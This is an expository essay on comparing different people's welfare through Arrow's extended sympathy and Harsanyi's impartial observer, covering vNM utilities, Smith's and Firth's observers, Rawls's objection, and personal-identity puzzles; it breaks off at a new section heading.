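# Extended sympathy and the impartial observer as ways of comparing people's welfare

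## What has to be compared, and the proposal to imagine being the other person

Extended sympathy is a method for comparing how well off different people are. Someone who uses it imagines being each of two people, with that person's tastes and in that person's situation, and judges which would be better. The American economist Kenneth Arrow discussed such judgements in 1963. In the 1950s, the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi proposed a closely related idea, the impartial observer, who ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being any member of each. Both ideas belong to welfare economics and social choice theory, which study how to rank policies for a group based on the good of its members. Philosophers have since used them to explain what it means for one person to be better off than another.

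### Why policies need comparisons between people

Suppose a government must choose one of three policies, x, y and z, and the choice affects two people, Ana and Ben. Ana likes x best, then y, then z. Ben's ranking is the reverse. The least controversial rule for choosing on other people's behalf is the Pareto principle, which ranks one policy above another if everyone prefers it. The rule doesn't help here, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair.

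Large parts of economics do not require comparing different people's welfare. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, includes among these the study of demand and the conditions for Pareto optimality (a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses), but holds that questions of equality and distribution do require such comparisons. Some economists tried to give policy advice without them by asking whether the winners from a change could in principle compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that this test implicitly makes a very implausible comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everybody, however rich they already are.

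We might need to compare either people's levels of welfare or the sizes of their gains and losses. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, for instance that Ana under x is better off than Ben under y. A unit comparison is a judgement that one person gains more than another loses. In Greaves and Lederman's example, a donor who pays $5 towards mosquito nets loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. One could make that judgement without knowing who was better off to begin with.

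Everyday comparisons are mostly of this second sort. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. That friend may well already be the happiest of them, but this does not affect the answer. Moral theories also differ in which comparisons they need. Under utilitarianism, a government should maximise the sum of everyone's utility, which requires unit comparisons but not level comparisons. A rule that puts the worst-off person first requires a level comparison to identify that person.

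### What one person's preferences contain

The numbers 3, 2, 1 can represent Ana's ranking of the three policies, and so can 100, 2, 1, because only their order matters. Economists call such numbers ordinal utility. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences also matter, so one can compare Ana's gain from moving from z to y with her gain from moving from y to x.

To get from the first to the second one has to learn more about Ana, and the standard way, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask her about lotteries. Offer her a choice between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if p is close to 0 she takes y. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which she does not mind which she gets. Say that it is 4/9. Now put x at 1 and z at 0. Expected utility theory values a lottery by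 multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up, so y must stand at

4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 0 = 4/9.

These are von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to z and 10 to x, the same answer from Ana would have given y a utility of 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 1 = 5. In general, if the function u represents her preferences over lotteries, then so does α + ρu for any number α and any positive ρ. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

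The ratios between differences stay put. On both of Ana's scales the step from y to x is 5/4 of the step from z to y, and Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, identifies such ratios with the rate at which a person would trade a small shift in one probability against a small shift in another. Harsanyi has a simpler test with even chances. Applied here, it makes Ana's step from y to x the larger one exactly if she would rather toss a coin between x and z than have y for certain. (Whether a larger difference in vNM utility is also a larger difference in welfare is a further question, and people dispute it.)

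Ben can answer the same sort of question. His best policy is z and his worst is x. Suppose he finds y exactly as good as a 4/7 chance of z and a 3/7 chance of x. If we assign 2 to x and 9 to z, then y gets 6.

So there are two scales, and nothing in either person's answers connects them. On the scales just chosen, Ana gains 5 and Ben loses 4 in a switch from y to x. If we double all of Ben's numbers, his loss becomes 8, which is more than Ana's gain. If we instead subtract 3 from each of his original numbers, his number under y falls from 6, just above Ana's 5, to 3, which is below it. The first change reverses a unit comparison and the second a level comparison, but Ben's preferences permit both, since he would still make every choice between lotteries exactly as before.

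The problem is hardest for those who think that a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied. As Greaves and Lederman point out, someone who identifies welfare with pleasure can at least look for similarities between brain states, whereas the preference theorist starts with one ranking for Ana and a separate one for Ben. The preference theorist seems to lack a common yardstick, or what Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called in 1957 an "outside thing" that both people could measure.

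Economists are still looking for a common yardstick. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from the special case in which some good adds to everyone's utility one for one, so that a utility difference of t means t more units of that good. They then generalise the good to any suitable family of transformations of the social state. Their method uses ordinary preferences over outcomes and determines each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it can be used to compare units of utility between people but not levels. Where several yardsticks fit the same preferences, they can yield different social rankings, and a planner needs a further economic or moral reason to choose one. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their numbers reflect what anyone feels.

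### Arrow's and Harsanyi's proposal

Arrow was at first sceptical about comparing people's welfare. In 1951 he wrote that it seemed to make no sense to add one individual's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). His theorem concerns rules that use only individuals' separate preference orderings. He proved that, with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy a short list of conditions, which include respect for unanimous preferences and the absence of a dictator.

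In the 1963 edition of the same book, Arrow considered a richer kind of judgement, called extended sympathy. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, gives its form as the claim that alternative x is better, or worse, for individual i than alternative y is for individual j. In a 1978 article, which appeared in Spanish as Arrow (2014), *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, Arrow treats this judgement as a hypothetical choice. Nobody can choose to be someone else, but he does not think this rules the judgement out, since a sick person prefers being well whether or not a cure exists. He also suggests counting everything that determines a person's satisfaction among that person's goods, including the capacity to enjoy wine as well as the wine itself.

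Harsanyi took a different approach in 1953, asking what makes a judgement about society moral rather than an expression of self-interest. He answered, as Mongin quotes him, that the person judging should be in "complete ignorance" of their own position in the society. He took this to mean that they have an equal chance of occupying each position. William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945, in which the observer does not know what income they will have but keeps their own preferences.

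In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi departed from Vickrey's version by requiring that the observer have an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, with that person's subjective attitudes as well as their objective conditions. The observer must therefore judge each position by the "attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position". Hammond illustrates the difference with a cricket lover and a baseball fan who are to spend the day together at one match or the other. An observer who applied their own tastes would learn only which game they preferred to watch themselves. Harsanyi's observer has to weigh being the cricket lover at a baseball game against being the baseball fan at a cricket match.

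In both proposals, the observer ranks what later writers represent as pairs. The pair (x, i), called an extended alternative, stands for being in social state x as person i, with i's tastes and circumstances. A preference between two such pairs is an extended preference. Greaves and Lederman explain that a single ranking of pairs already has the structure of a set of level comparisons, and that if the observer also ranks lotteries over pairs, the vNM method yields unit comparisons too. The observer's preference ordering provides the common standard that the two separate rankings lacked.

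### Ana and Ben in numbers

Suppose that an observer has thought about being Ana and being Ben under each of the policies, and arrives at these numbers:

| Policy | Being Ana | Being Ben |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 |
| y | 5 | 6 |
| z | 1 | 9 |

If we use only their order, they rank six extended alternatives from best to worst: (x, Ana), (z, Ben), (y, Ben), (y, Ana), (x, Ben), (z, Ana). This list contains Ana's own ranking and Ben's, and the observer has added the way the two interleave. There are twenty ways to merge two rankings of three items without ties, and Ana's and Ben's preferences are compatible with all of them.

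The numbers can also represent more than order. Each column fits the lottery answers that Ana and Ben gave above, and the observer's answers to two more lottery questions are enough to connect the columns. Suppose the observer considers a lottery between being Ana under x and being Ana under z. The table implies that this lottery is exactly as good as being Ben under x for certain when the chance of being Ana under x is 1/9, since 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 1 = 2. To match being Ben under z, the chance must be 8/9. These two answers place Ben's worst and best outcomes on Ana's scale, and Ben's own answer of 4/7 then puts y at 6. The observer's two judgements therefore settle a zero and a unit, which are all that the separate preferences left open between Ana and Ben.

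Harsanyi's version adds lotteries to the ranking in Arrow's. The difference matters because, as Harsanyi notes, an economist who accepts only ordinal utility can consistently compare levels of utility between people, but not units. If Ana's gains can be compared with Ben's, then any two of Ana's gains can be compared with each other through Ben's, which makes her utility cardinal.

To fill in such a table and use it, an observer has to take several steps, in this order:

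1. Settle who is to judge, and what that person may know. A close friend of Ana's who knows which of the two is Ana may favour her without noticing.
2. Describe the positions. The pair (x, Ana) might cover only her income and health under x, or her upbringing and character as well. Mongin remarks that the assumption that an observer can rank such pairs is light on the first reading and heavy on the second.
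3. Take on the other person's tastes. Down Ana's column the order must be x, y, z, even if the observer would personally hate to live under x. This requirement is the acceptance principle.
4. Compare across the columns, for example being Ben under y with being Ana under y. Neither Ana's preferences nor Ben's constrain the answer.
5. Look at what other observers conclude. A second observer could respect both columns just as faithfully and still put Ana above Ben under y.
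6. Choose a rule that turns the numbers into a ranking of policies. With this table, a rule that adds the two columns puts x first, and a rule that looks to the worse-off person puts y first.

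## Choosing the observer: from Adam Smith's spectator to Harsanyi's

The first step is to choose the observer. Campbell (2018) notes in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Harsanyi called his theory a modern restatement of Adam Smith's. Philosophers also often mention the "ideal observer" that the American philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Smith, Harsanyi and Firth gave their observers different knowledge and designed them for different purposes.

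### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith wanted to explain how people judge conduct, including their own. Suppose Ben turns up ten minutes late for lunch and Ana is furious. A neighbour who hears about it imagines the situation and finds he would have been mildly annoyed. He can't share her fury, so he disapproves of it. If Ben had missed her wedding, the neighbour might have shared the fury and approved. For Smith, approving of someone's feelings is the same as noticing that one entirely sympathises with them.

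Smith says that to judge himself, a person has to look from the outside, as if divided into an examiner and the person examined. Someone who had grown up alone could no more think about the merits of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people provide one, but they are often misinformed or have something at stake. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* explains that this bothers us because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. (Smith thinks that a man applauded for something he didn't do should feel that the applause belongs to somebody else.) We therefore learn to imagine a better bystander, who knows the facts and has no connection with anyone involved.

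When two people's interests conflict, Smith wants us to look at them "with the eyes of a third person". This person knows which of the two is Ana, which is Ben, and what each stands to lose. He is impartial because he has no tie to either of them, and his impartiality involves no lottery or ignorance. Ignorance is one of the two faults that make real bystanders unreliable.

The spectator still needs a source for his standards. Smith observed that a degree of politeness highly esteemed in Russia would be considered rude at the French court, and he was partly willing to let such standards vary. Ben-Moshe suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. At first he applies his own society's standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. Later he can judge the standards themselves. In a slaveholding society, a spectator at the first stage might weigh the interests of "all concerned" quite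 fairly but count only the slaveholders, so his comparison of welfare would leave out the people they enslaved.

### Two ways of changing places

Smith used the word "sympathy" for two different acts of imagination. In Part I of his book, the spectator imagines himself in another person's situation, while in Part VII he imagines being the other person.

In Part I, Smith describes a mother who hears her sick baby moaning. Her idea of what the baby suffers includes her own awareness of its helplessness and her own fear of how the illness may end. Smith adds that the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. The mother's distress would therefore be a poor guide for an observer who wanted to rank being that baby against being someone else.

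In Part VII, Smith gives the example of consoling a parent whose only son has died. He says he considers what he would suffer if he really were the parent, not what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died. He therefore changes persons and characters as well as circumstances. Harsanyi asked very nearly the same of his observer in 1955, but Smith had a different purpose. He was arguing against philosophers who derived moral approval from self-love, and his point was that grief of this kind is felt entirely on the other person's account.

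Ben-Moshe argues that the second kind of sympathy needs the impartial spectator's standpoint to develop fully, because self-love makes it hard to see things as others do. This kind of sympathy is in some tension with Smith's account of approval. If the neighbour took on everything about Ana, including her temper, he would be furious about the late lunch too, and if he did the same with everyone, he would approve of whatever anybody felt. He has to keep some of his own character to judge her reaction, whereas an observer who only wants to know how good or bad the lunch was for Ana should take on hers completely.

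### Hume's less demanding standpoint

Smith's friend David Hume also wanted people to correct for their own position when they judge someone's character. He thought they should take up what he called a general point of view, by considering how the person's character affects those who have dealings with them. Two people with different interests can then discuss the same character from the same point of view.

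Hume's standpoint leaves out most of the knowledge that later philosophers gave their observers. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, quoted at length in Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), thinks this is an advantage. He argues that nobody can trace all the subtle and distant effects of a person's character, so people who tried to guess an all-knowing observer's reaction would disagree as much as before and have no common standard. Kawall replies that we need only predict such an observer's reactions reliably, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. He adds that we may use any method that works, such as talking to other people to uncover our own biases. This reply applies fairly well to comparisons of welfare, since someone who cannot imagine Ana's life in detail can still ask her about it.

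### Firth's ideal observer

Firth's observer was part of a theory about the meaning of moral words. To call an act right, on this theory, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth gave the observer these traits:

- Omniscience about all facts other than ethical ones. Firth did not think that any weaker condition could guarantee that the observer took every relevant fact into account.
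- Omnipercipience, which is an unlimited power to imagine those facts. Firth thought that we often treat strangers badly because we can't imagine their joys and sorrows as vividly as those of our brothers and sisters.
- Disinterestedness. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, sets out Firth's definition. A person has a "particular" interest in something if they want it, believe that it has some property that nobody could define without a proper name or a word like "I", and would want it less if they didn't believe this. If Carl favours policy z because it helps Ben, and would lose interest if it helped someone else in exactly Ben's situation, then Carl has a particular interest. The ideal observer is free of such interests.
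- Dispassionateness, meaning that the observer cannot feel emotions directed at particular individuals as such, for example jealousy or personal hatred.
- Consistency.
- Normal human psychology in every other respect.

Firth wrote that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". But he considered making the observer loving and compassionate, and decided against it. A compassionate person may well judge better than a cold one, but Firth thought this was because compassion tends to go with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Later writers often missed this. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare cited Firth for an observer "equally benevolent" to everyone affected, and that Richard Brandt discussed a second version of the theory with benevolence added. The benevolent spectator more likely comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote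 in 1863 that utilitarianism requires a person to be as impartial between their own happiness and other people's as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator".

Brandt had sympathy for the approach, but he doubted that the emotions of a being who knows everything would resemble ours, since it can't be surprised, disappointed or anxious about what will happen. He proposed that the observer need know only the facts that could change its reaction. Firth replied in 1955 that this brings in a second observer, who knows everything and so can tell which facts the first one needs.

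Brandt's other objection, which matters more for comparing welfare, is that two observers could have all of Firth's traits and still react differently to the same act. He thought psychological and anthropological research showed that people from different cultures might disagree even with the same knowledge and no personal stake. Firth answered that no such research could establish this. It would have to rule out gaps in knowledge, self-interest and failures to understand other people as causes of the disagreements we find, and nobody has ever studied people free of all three.

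Jaśtal considers the dispute undecided, because we cannot test how an ideal observer would react and can only extrapolate from our own reactions. But he thinks the burden on Firth is heavy. The clause about normal human psychology allows for different attitudes to risk, tastes for a quiet life, and levels of fear. Following the Polish philosopher W. Galewicz, Jaśtal asks how much an ideal observer should fear suffering and death. An observer with neither fear would hardly be human, and it is hard to see how to choose the correct amount of each without making a moral judgement. The same question arises whenever an observer must decide whether someone who lives for years in severe pain is worse off than someone who dies young.

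### Harsanyi's observer and two kinds of impartiality

Harsanyi wrote that the moral point of view is essentially that of "a sympathetic but impartial observer". "Sympathetic" means only that the observer takes on other people's tastes, so he need not be kind. He is impartial because he doesn't know which of these people he will be.

Mongin distinguishes two notions of impartiality that are easily confused in discussions of Harsanyi. Impartiality broadly means disregarding what is irrelevant. One way to disregard something is not to know it, as when an examiner marks papers without names. Another is to know it and treat people equally anyway, as when a mother knows which of her twins is which and cares equally about both. Smith's spectator is impartial in roughly the same way as the mother, except that he has no special tie to either child. Harsanyi's observer is closer to the examiner, although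 the identity he doesn't know is his own.

The observer's ignorance is otherwise very limited. He has to know what x, y and z would do to Ana and to Ben, and what it is like to have each person's tastes, which requires much of Firth's omniscience and omnipercipience. He cares how things go for Ben because he might be Ben, so, as Campbell remarks, he can arrive at utilitarian preferences while thinking only of his own interests.

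The two notions can lead to different policies. With the numbers in the first section, Harsanyi's observer sees x as an even chance of a life at 10 or a life at 2, and he has to decide whether that gamble is better than y, an even chance of 5 or 6. Someone who knows that Ana gets the 10 and Ben the 2, and who cares equally about both, doesn't face a gamble. Her equal concern isn't enough to determine her choice, because she might add up the numbers and choose x, or she might choose y because Ben would do so badly under x.

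Mongin finds two steps in Harsanyi's argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and thinks neither is logically compelling. Rawls rejected the second step. Mongin recommends starting with impartiality as ignorance and then checking whether equal treatment follows. Assuming both at the outset makes the argument much less interesting, because it was meant to derive a substantial moral conclusion from a theory of rational choice with as few ethical premises as possible.

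### Rawls's objection that the spectator merges people

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that classical utilitarianism is closely related to the idea of an impartial, sympathetic spectator, and he thought that this counted against it. A person may reasonably undergo a painful operation this year to be healthy next year, because the one who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. A spectator who experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own will weigh Ben's losses against Ana's gains in the same way. He organises "the desires of all persons into one coherent system of desire" (Rawls, quoted by Ben-Moshe). But no one person has all of these desires. When the government switches from y to x, Ben falls from 6 to 2, and Ana's gain of 5 does not compensate him. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between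 persons.

A utilitarian can reply that weighing one person's gain against another's loss doesn't require confusing the two people. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients knows they are different people, and still has to ask which of them would benefit more. Rules that favour the worse-off also impose losses on one person for the sake of another. If we choose y over x, for example, Ana loses 5 so that Ben can gain 4. These replies seem only to shift the disagreement to when such a loss is justified, and a follower of Rawls will say that a larger total is not enough. Derek Parfit gave utilitarians a bolder answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that the parts of one life are united largely by memory, intention and other psychological connections, which come in degrees. If so, the boundary between two lives may be less deep than Rawls supposed, and a utilitarian could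 give it little weight without having overlooked it.

Either way, the objection concerns what the spectator does with his comparisons, since an observer who judges that being Ben under x is worse than being Ana under y has not yet traded one person's interests for another's. Ben-Moshe denies that the charge applies to Smith, because Smith's spectator understands each person's interests within that person's own perspective and doesn't try to maximise anything. Harsanyi's observer is a less clear case. He expects to live only one of the lives, so he doesn't fuse them as Rawls described. But he treats Ben's life as one possible outcome of a gamble, and Ben could complain that he himself never had any chance of being Ana.

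### What each observer can deliver

Suppose Ben lies to Ana about policy z to win her vote for it. Smith's spectator cannot share Ben's motives, so he disapproves of the lie. He can do so without considering whether Ben would be better off under z than Ana would be under x.

Firth's observer reacts to the lie, and perhaps to the policy too, and on Firth's theory the reaction determines whether they are wrong. The listed traits do not confine the observer to welfare, so it might object to dishonesty as such. Brandt thought one of the theory's merits was that it could explain why the actions we call right and wrong are so varied. But we cannot infer how well off anyone is under z from a verdict that z is wrong.

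Harsanyi's observer takes account of the lie only if it changes what it is like to be Ana or Ben. But unlike the other two, he ranks the six positions and then the three policies.

It is fair to call Smith a precursor of Harsanyi because Smith described imagining oneself as another person, character included, and because he thought that moral judgement requires stepping back from one's own interests. The label misleads if it suggests that Smith supported Harsanyi's conclusion. His spectator never wonders who he will be, and he adds nothing up. (Kawall notes that scholars dispute whether Smith and Hume even held an ideal observer theory, though he thinks that they were at least clear precursors of it.)

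Firth spelled out the knowledge and imagination that Harsanyi's observer would need, but he used them to define moral truth, not to choose between lives. Brandt's objection to Firth also applies to Harsanyi's observers. Two of them could know everything about Ana and Ben and still disagree about whose life they would rather have.

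## Saying what it means to be in another person's position

The position (y, Ben) is harder to describe than it looks. Suppose the observer is Ana herself. Read literally, (y, Ben) is then a state of affairs in which Ana is Ben. That is impossible, because they are two people and no policy or accident of history could have made them one. People can want impossible things without realising they are impossible, as some mathematicians once hoped to square the circle. But Ana knows she couldn't be Ben, so when she prefers (y, Ben) to (y, Ana), it is unclear what she is preferring to what.

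### Imagining being Napoleon

People talk about being someone else as if it posed no problem. Greaves and Lederman point out that saying John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus is just as acceptable in English as saying which of two bikes he would prefer to ride. People also seem able to imagine being someone else. In *Problems of the Self*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams calls "I might have been somebody else" a very primitive and very real thought, and tries to find out what it could mean.

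Williams starts with an easy case, in which my parents emigrated when I was two. I would have had different memories and perhaps a different character, but I would still have been me. Next I suppose that I had different parents, or lived in a different century. If I keep going, I remove my body, my past and my character, leaving only a bare centre of consciousness. I then suppose that I might have been Napoleon, in a world exactly like ours except that Napoleon would have been me. I could bring only a bare consciousness to that world, and the real Napoleon already had one. Williams thinks that Leibniz may have had this in mind when he told a man who wished to be King of China that all the man wanted was to cease to exist and for there to be a king in China.

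Williams accepts that we can imagine being Napoleon. Someone doing so might picture the desolation at Austerlitz and be vaguely aware of being short and wearing a cockaded hat. But he is playing a part, as the actor Charles Boyer played Napoleon on screen, and the "I" in his fantasy refers to Napoleon. An essay in *Self to Self* (2005) adds that the fantasy is about Napoleon because it presents the battle as he experienced it, so he need not appear in the mental picture. For Williams, the fantasy does not show that the person having it could have been Napoleon, any more than the film shows that Boyer could have been.

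Ana can therefore imagine living under y as Ben does, and she may learn a good deal from doing so. But this doesn't yet explain how she could prefer that life for herself, since she is not in the life she has imagined.

Jerome Rothenberg raised a different objection against Harsanyi in 1961. If Ana must fully enter Ben's state of mind to make the comparison, she is no longer the one making it, but if she keeps enough of herself to go on judging, she hasn't fully entered his state of mind. Mongin finds the same objection in later work by Mamoru Kaneko and by Alfred MacKay, who wrote *Extended Sympathy and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1986). He replies that whether identification is self-defeating in this way depends on a detailed theory of personal identity, which economists would rather do without.

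### Judging who is better off

One could ask the observer to take on only those features of the other person that she could possibly have had. The American legal scholar Matthew Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers this proposal using the case of Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could have been a man, or poor, or a monarch, but plausibly nobody could have been born many centuries earlier than they were. If so, Sue could not have ruled Ptolemaic Egypt or written *Hamlet*, and she would have to leave these things out, even though they may be part of what made those lives good or bad.

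Asking Sue to compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside doesn't help much either. Adler imagines a man called Fakespeare, who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but whose plays are junk. Adler thinks that Shakespeare's life is much better. (Someone who identifies welfare with pleasure will disagree.)

Adler's own solution relies on sympathy, by which he means caring about a person, rather than empathy, which means taking up that person's point of view. To compare two policies for Ben, Ana asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Ben. This doesn't require her to become Ben, so Sue can do the same for Cleopatra despite their different dates of birth.

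This method fails for comparisons between two people. Ana would have to care only about Ben and, at the same time, only about herself, which Adler likens to asking what someone would prefer when simultaneously calm and panicky. So in these cases he asks the observer for a judgement. For Adler, Ana's "extended preference" for (y, Ben) over (y, Ana) is her judgement that, under y, Ben is better off than she is.

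The proposal avoids the puzzle about identity and filters out preferences that have nothing to do with welfare. An observer who believes strongly that wrongdoers should be punished might sincerely prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes punishment. He would still judge that the one in prison is worse off.

Greaves and Lederman object that this gives up the original project, which was to explain comparisons of welfare through preferences. The judgement that Ben is better off than Ana is a belief, and it presupposes that there is already something for it to be right or wrong about. A preference theorist might answer that preferences are a kind of belief about what is better. But then y would be better for Ana than z just because she believed it was. Greaves and Lederman allow that being cool may be nothing more than being thought cool, but they doubt that being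 good for someone works the same way. Adler's account is therefore most useful to people who have some other view of what welfare is and want to know how to apply it to Ana and Ben.

### Waking up with no memory

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's earlier book on the subject, tries to keep a role for preferences. In his thought experiment, Ana wakes up with amnesia so extreme that she has forgotten who she is and temporarily lost all her ordinary preferences, though she keeps her extended ones. She will soon find out that she is, and has been all along, either Ana or Ben. Voorhoeve asks which she would rather learn.

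This version does not ask her to imagine turning into someone else. If she is Ana, she could never have been Ben, but she doesn't yet know that she is Ana. Voorhoeve thinks the experiment works if being the same person means having the same body and brain. The person in the bed keeps the same body and brain when the amnesia lifts, whoever she turns out to be.

It works less well on theories that tie identity to psychology. Voorhoeve cites David Lewis, who held that being the same person requires enough similarity in memories, beliefs, values and aims. The amnesiac has no memories, and the view of the good life that guides her extended preferences may be nothing like Ben's. On Lewis's theory, she may be too unlike Ben for her to suppose that she is him. Derek Parfit held that identity does not require these connections, but that they are what matters in survival. If he was right, the amnesiac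 could be Ben and still have little self-interested concern for how his life goes.

Greaves and Lederman find it implausible that one person's mind must remain so similar over time. They also think that Voorhoeve confuses having preferences with knowing what they are, because an amnesiac could have all of Ben's preferences without being aware of them.

Adler's objection to using amnesia is different and seems harder to answer. Those who base welfare on preferences usually count only informed ones, and being informed includes knowing where one's preferences came from. Suppose Ana would rather be Ben because her parents taught her that only lives like his are worth living. She might discount that preference if she remembered her childhood, but the amnesia prevents this.

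### Preferences about who one is

Greaves and Lederman argue that amnesia is unnecessary, because philosophers already have to make sense of very similar attitudes for reasons unrelated to welfare. They take two examples from 1979. John Perry described noticing in a supermarket that somebody was spilling sugar, and trying to find out who, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He stopped and straightened the sack because he realised that *he himself* was making a mess. Thinking that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him stop unless he also knew that he was John Perry. Lewis described a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume. His delusion is a belief about himself, of the sort that he would express with the word "I".

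Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating, or *de se*. One way to represent them uses centred worlds. A centred world is a pair consisting of a possible world and an individual in it, called the centre. For simplicity, suppose that there are only three possible worlds, one for each policy, and that Ana and Ben are the only people in them. This gives six centred worlds, and we can represent a belief by the set of those in which it is true:

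- "The government chose x" is {(x, Ana), (x, Ben)}. It contains both centres because the belief is true whoever one is.
- "I am Ben" is {(x, Ben), (y, Ben), (z, Ben)}.
- "Ana is Ben" is the empty set, because there is no world in which it is true.

In this framework, Ana's preference for being Ben is a ranking of the centred world (y, Ben) above (y, Ana). Both are possible, since each consists of a world in which the government chooses y and a person who lives there. The original puzzle arose from treating her preference as one about the impossible claim that Ana is Ben. Her ordinary preferences are the special case in which the centre stays the same, as when she ranks (x, Ana) above (y, Ana).

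The framework also makes Leibniz's remark less troubling. The pairs (y, Ana) and (y, Ben) share the same world, so the same people exist in both and the same things happen to them. Williams was right that nothing in history would be different if he "had been" Napoleon, but a preference about who one is need not be a preference about how history goes. Similarly, Perry's discovery about himself need not have told him anything about the supermarket that an onlooker didn't know.

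Greaves and Lederman argue that Ana can know that she is Ana and still rank (y, Ben) above (y, Ana). Heimson's belief depends on a mistake about who he is, but Ana's preference does not require such a mistake, because preferences differ from beliefs in this respect. Arrow's sick person, for example, can prefer being well while knowing that there is no cure, but could not coherently expect to recover.

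A similar distinction answers Rothenberg's objection. Ben's tastes are part of what Ana ranks, and she does not need to have them while ranking. In the same way, a person who is awake but tired can prefer to be asleep.

Adler had considered self-locating preferences and rejected them. He thinks that someone who knows who she is can treat "I am the queen of Egypt" only as make-believe, and that preferences about fiction are a poor guide to welfare. Sue might prefer the story of an addict who dies just after resolving to quit because it is more dramatic than the story of a contented accountant, though she would much rather live as the accountant. But Sue could have lived either life, so the problem is her reason for preferring the addict's story, not the impossibility of being the person in it. We can ask her to rank them as lives to live. It is still doubtful whether people can care, in anything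 like a self-interested way, about positions that they know could never be theirs. This is a reason to question how much such preferences are worth, but not whether they have an object.

Greaves and Lederman's more general argument is that we must make sense of the beliefs in Perry's and Lewis's examples somehow, and that whatever account succeeds should work for preferences too. They don't base their case on centred worlds, and one of them suspects that this framework isn't the best treatment of the examples.

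### Three readings of the pair

So far "Ben" in (y, Ben) has stood for Ben himself. Mongin points out that the second term could also stand for properties of Ben's preferences, such as how much he dislikes risk, or for the causes of those preferences, such as his wealth. Suppose Ana grew up poor and now cares most about a secure income, while Ben grew up among musicians and cares most about having his evenings free. An observer, Carl, has to compare their positions under y.

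| What the second term stands for | What Carl asks himself |
|---|---|
| A name | Would I rather be Ben under y, or Ana under y? |
| Traits of the person's preferences | Would I rather live under y caring most about free evenings, or caring most about a secure income? |
| Causes of the person's preferences | Would I rather live under y after a childhood among musicians, or after a childhood in poverty, with whatever tastes each would have given me? |

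Carl has to think about being Ben only when Ben's position is identified by name. When it is identified by traits or causes, Carl thinks about being Carl with a different mind or a different past. The reading that uses the name also fits centred worlds most directly. A description can't fully replace the name because, as Mongin says of a man named John, there is a sense in which a person's identity is more than any list of abstract features.

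Mongin reads Harsanyi as saying that to be in Ben's position is to be subject to the causes of Ben's preferences. Carl can then use what he knows about psychology to work out how a childhood among musicians would have shaped him, and consider whether he would prefer that, without having to reproduce Ben's feelings in himself. The preference is plainly Carl's own, so Rothenberg's objection doesn't arise. Harsanyi hoped that appealing to causes would also show that all observers must agree. The approach assumes that a person could have had different preferences and still been the same person, since otherwise Carl could not be subject to the causes of Ben's preferences and remain Carl.

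Adler objects that considering only the causes of a person's preferences leaves too much out. Suppose Ben has a mild health problem that he would rather not have, but that doesn't influence how he ranks anything. Carl would ignore it because it isn't a cause of Ben's preferences, although it makes Ben's life a little worse. A fairly natural repair for Harsanyi is to include the health problem among the objective circumstances that his observer also takes on. This doesn't work for circumstances that Carl could not possibly have been in. Those may matter little when he compares two neighbours, but they matter a great deal when Sue compares Cleopatra with Shakespeare.

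People face choices that would change their tastes. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes Paul, who can go to art school and become a struggling artist, or business school and become a successful banker. Business school would replace his artistic preferences with a banker's. Paul can compare these futures and even use lotteries to put numbers on them. On a scale where 0 is being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes and 1 is being a successful artist with an artist's tastes, he might put being a struggling artist who still loves art at 0.8 and being a contented banker at 0.3.

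Paul's preference is coherent, and it raises no difficulty about being someone else, since both futures are his own. But if he went to business school, he might come to rate the banker's life at 1, the best on his new scale. We can't tell from the description of the two futures which of these ratings measures how well off he would be.

Ana is in the same position with respect to Ben. If Greaves and Lederman are right, she can coherently rank (y, Ben) either above or below (y, Ana). They also argue that extended preferences are a poor foundation for comparing welfare, for reasons unrelated to coherence. Centred worlds alone don't even require Ana to share Ben's own ranking of (z, Ben) above (x, Ben).

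## Adopting the other person's tastes

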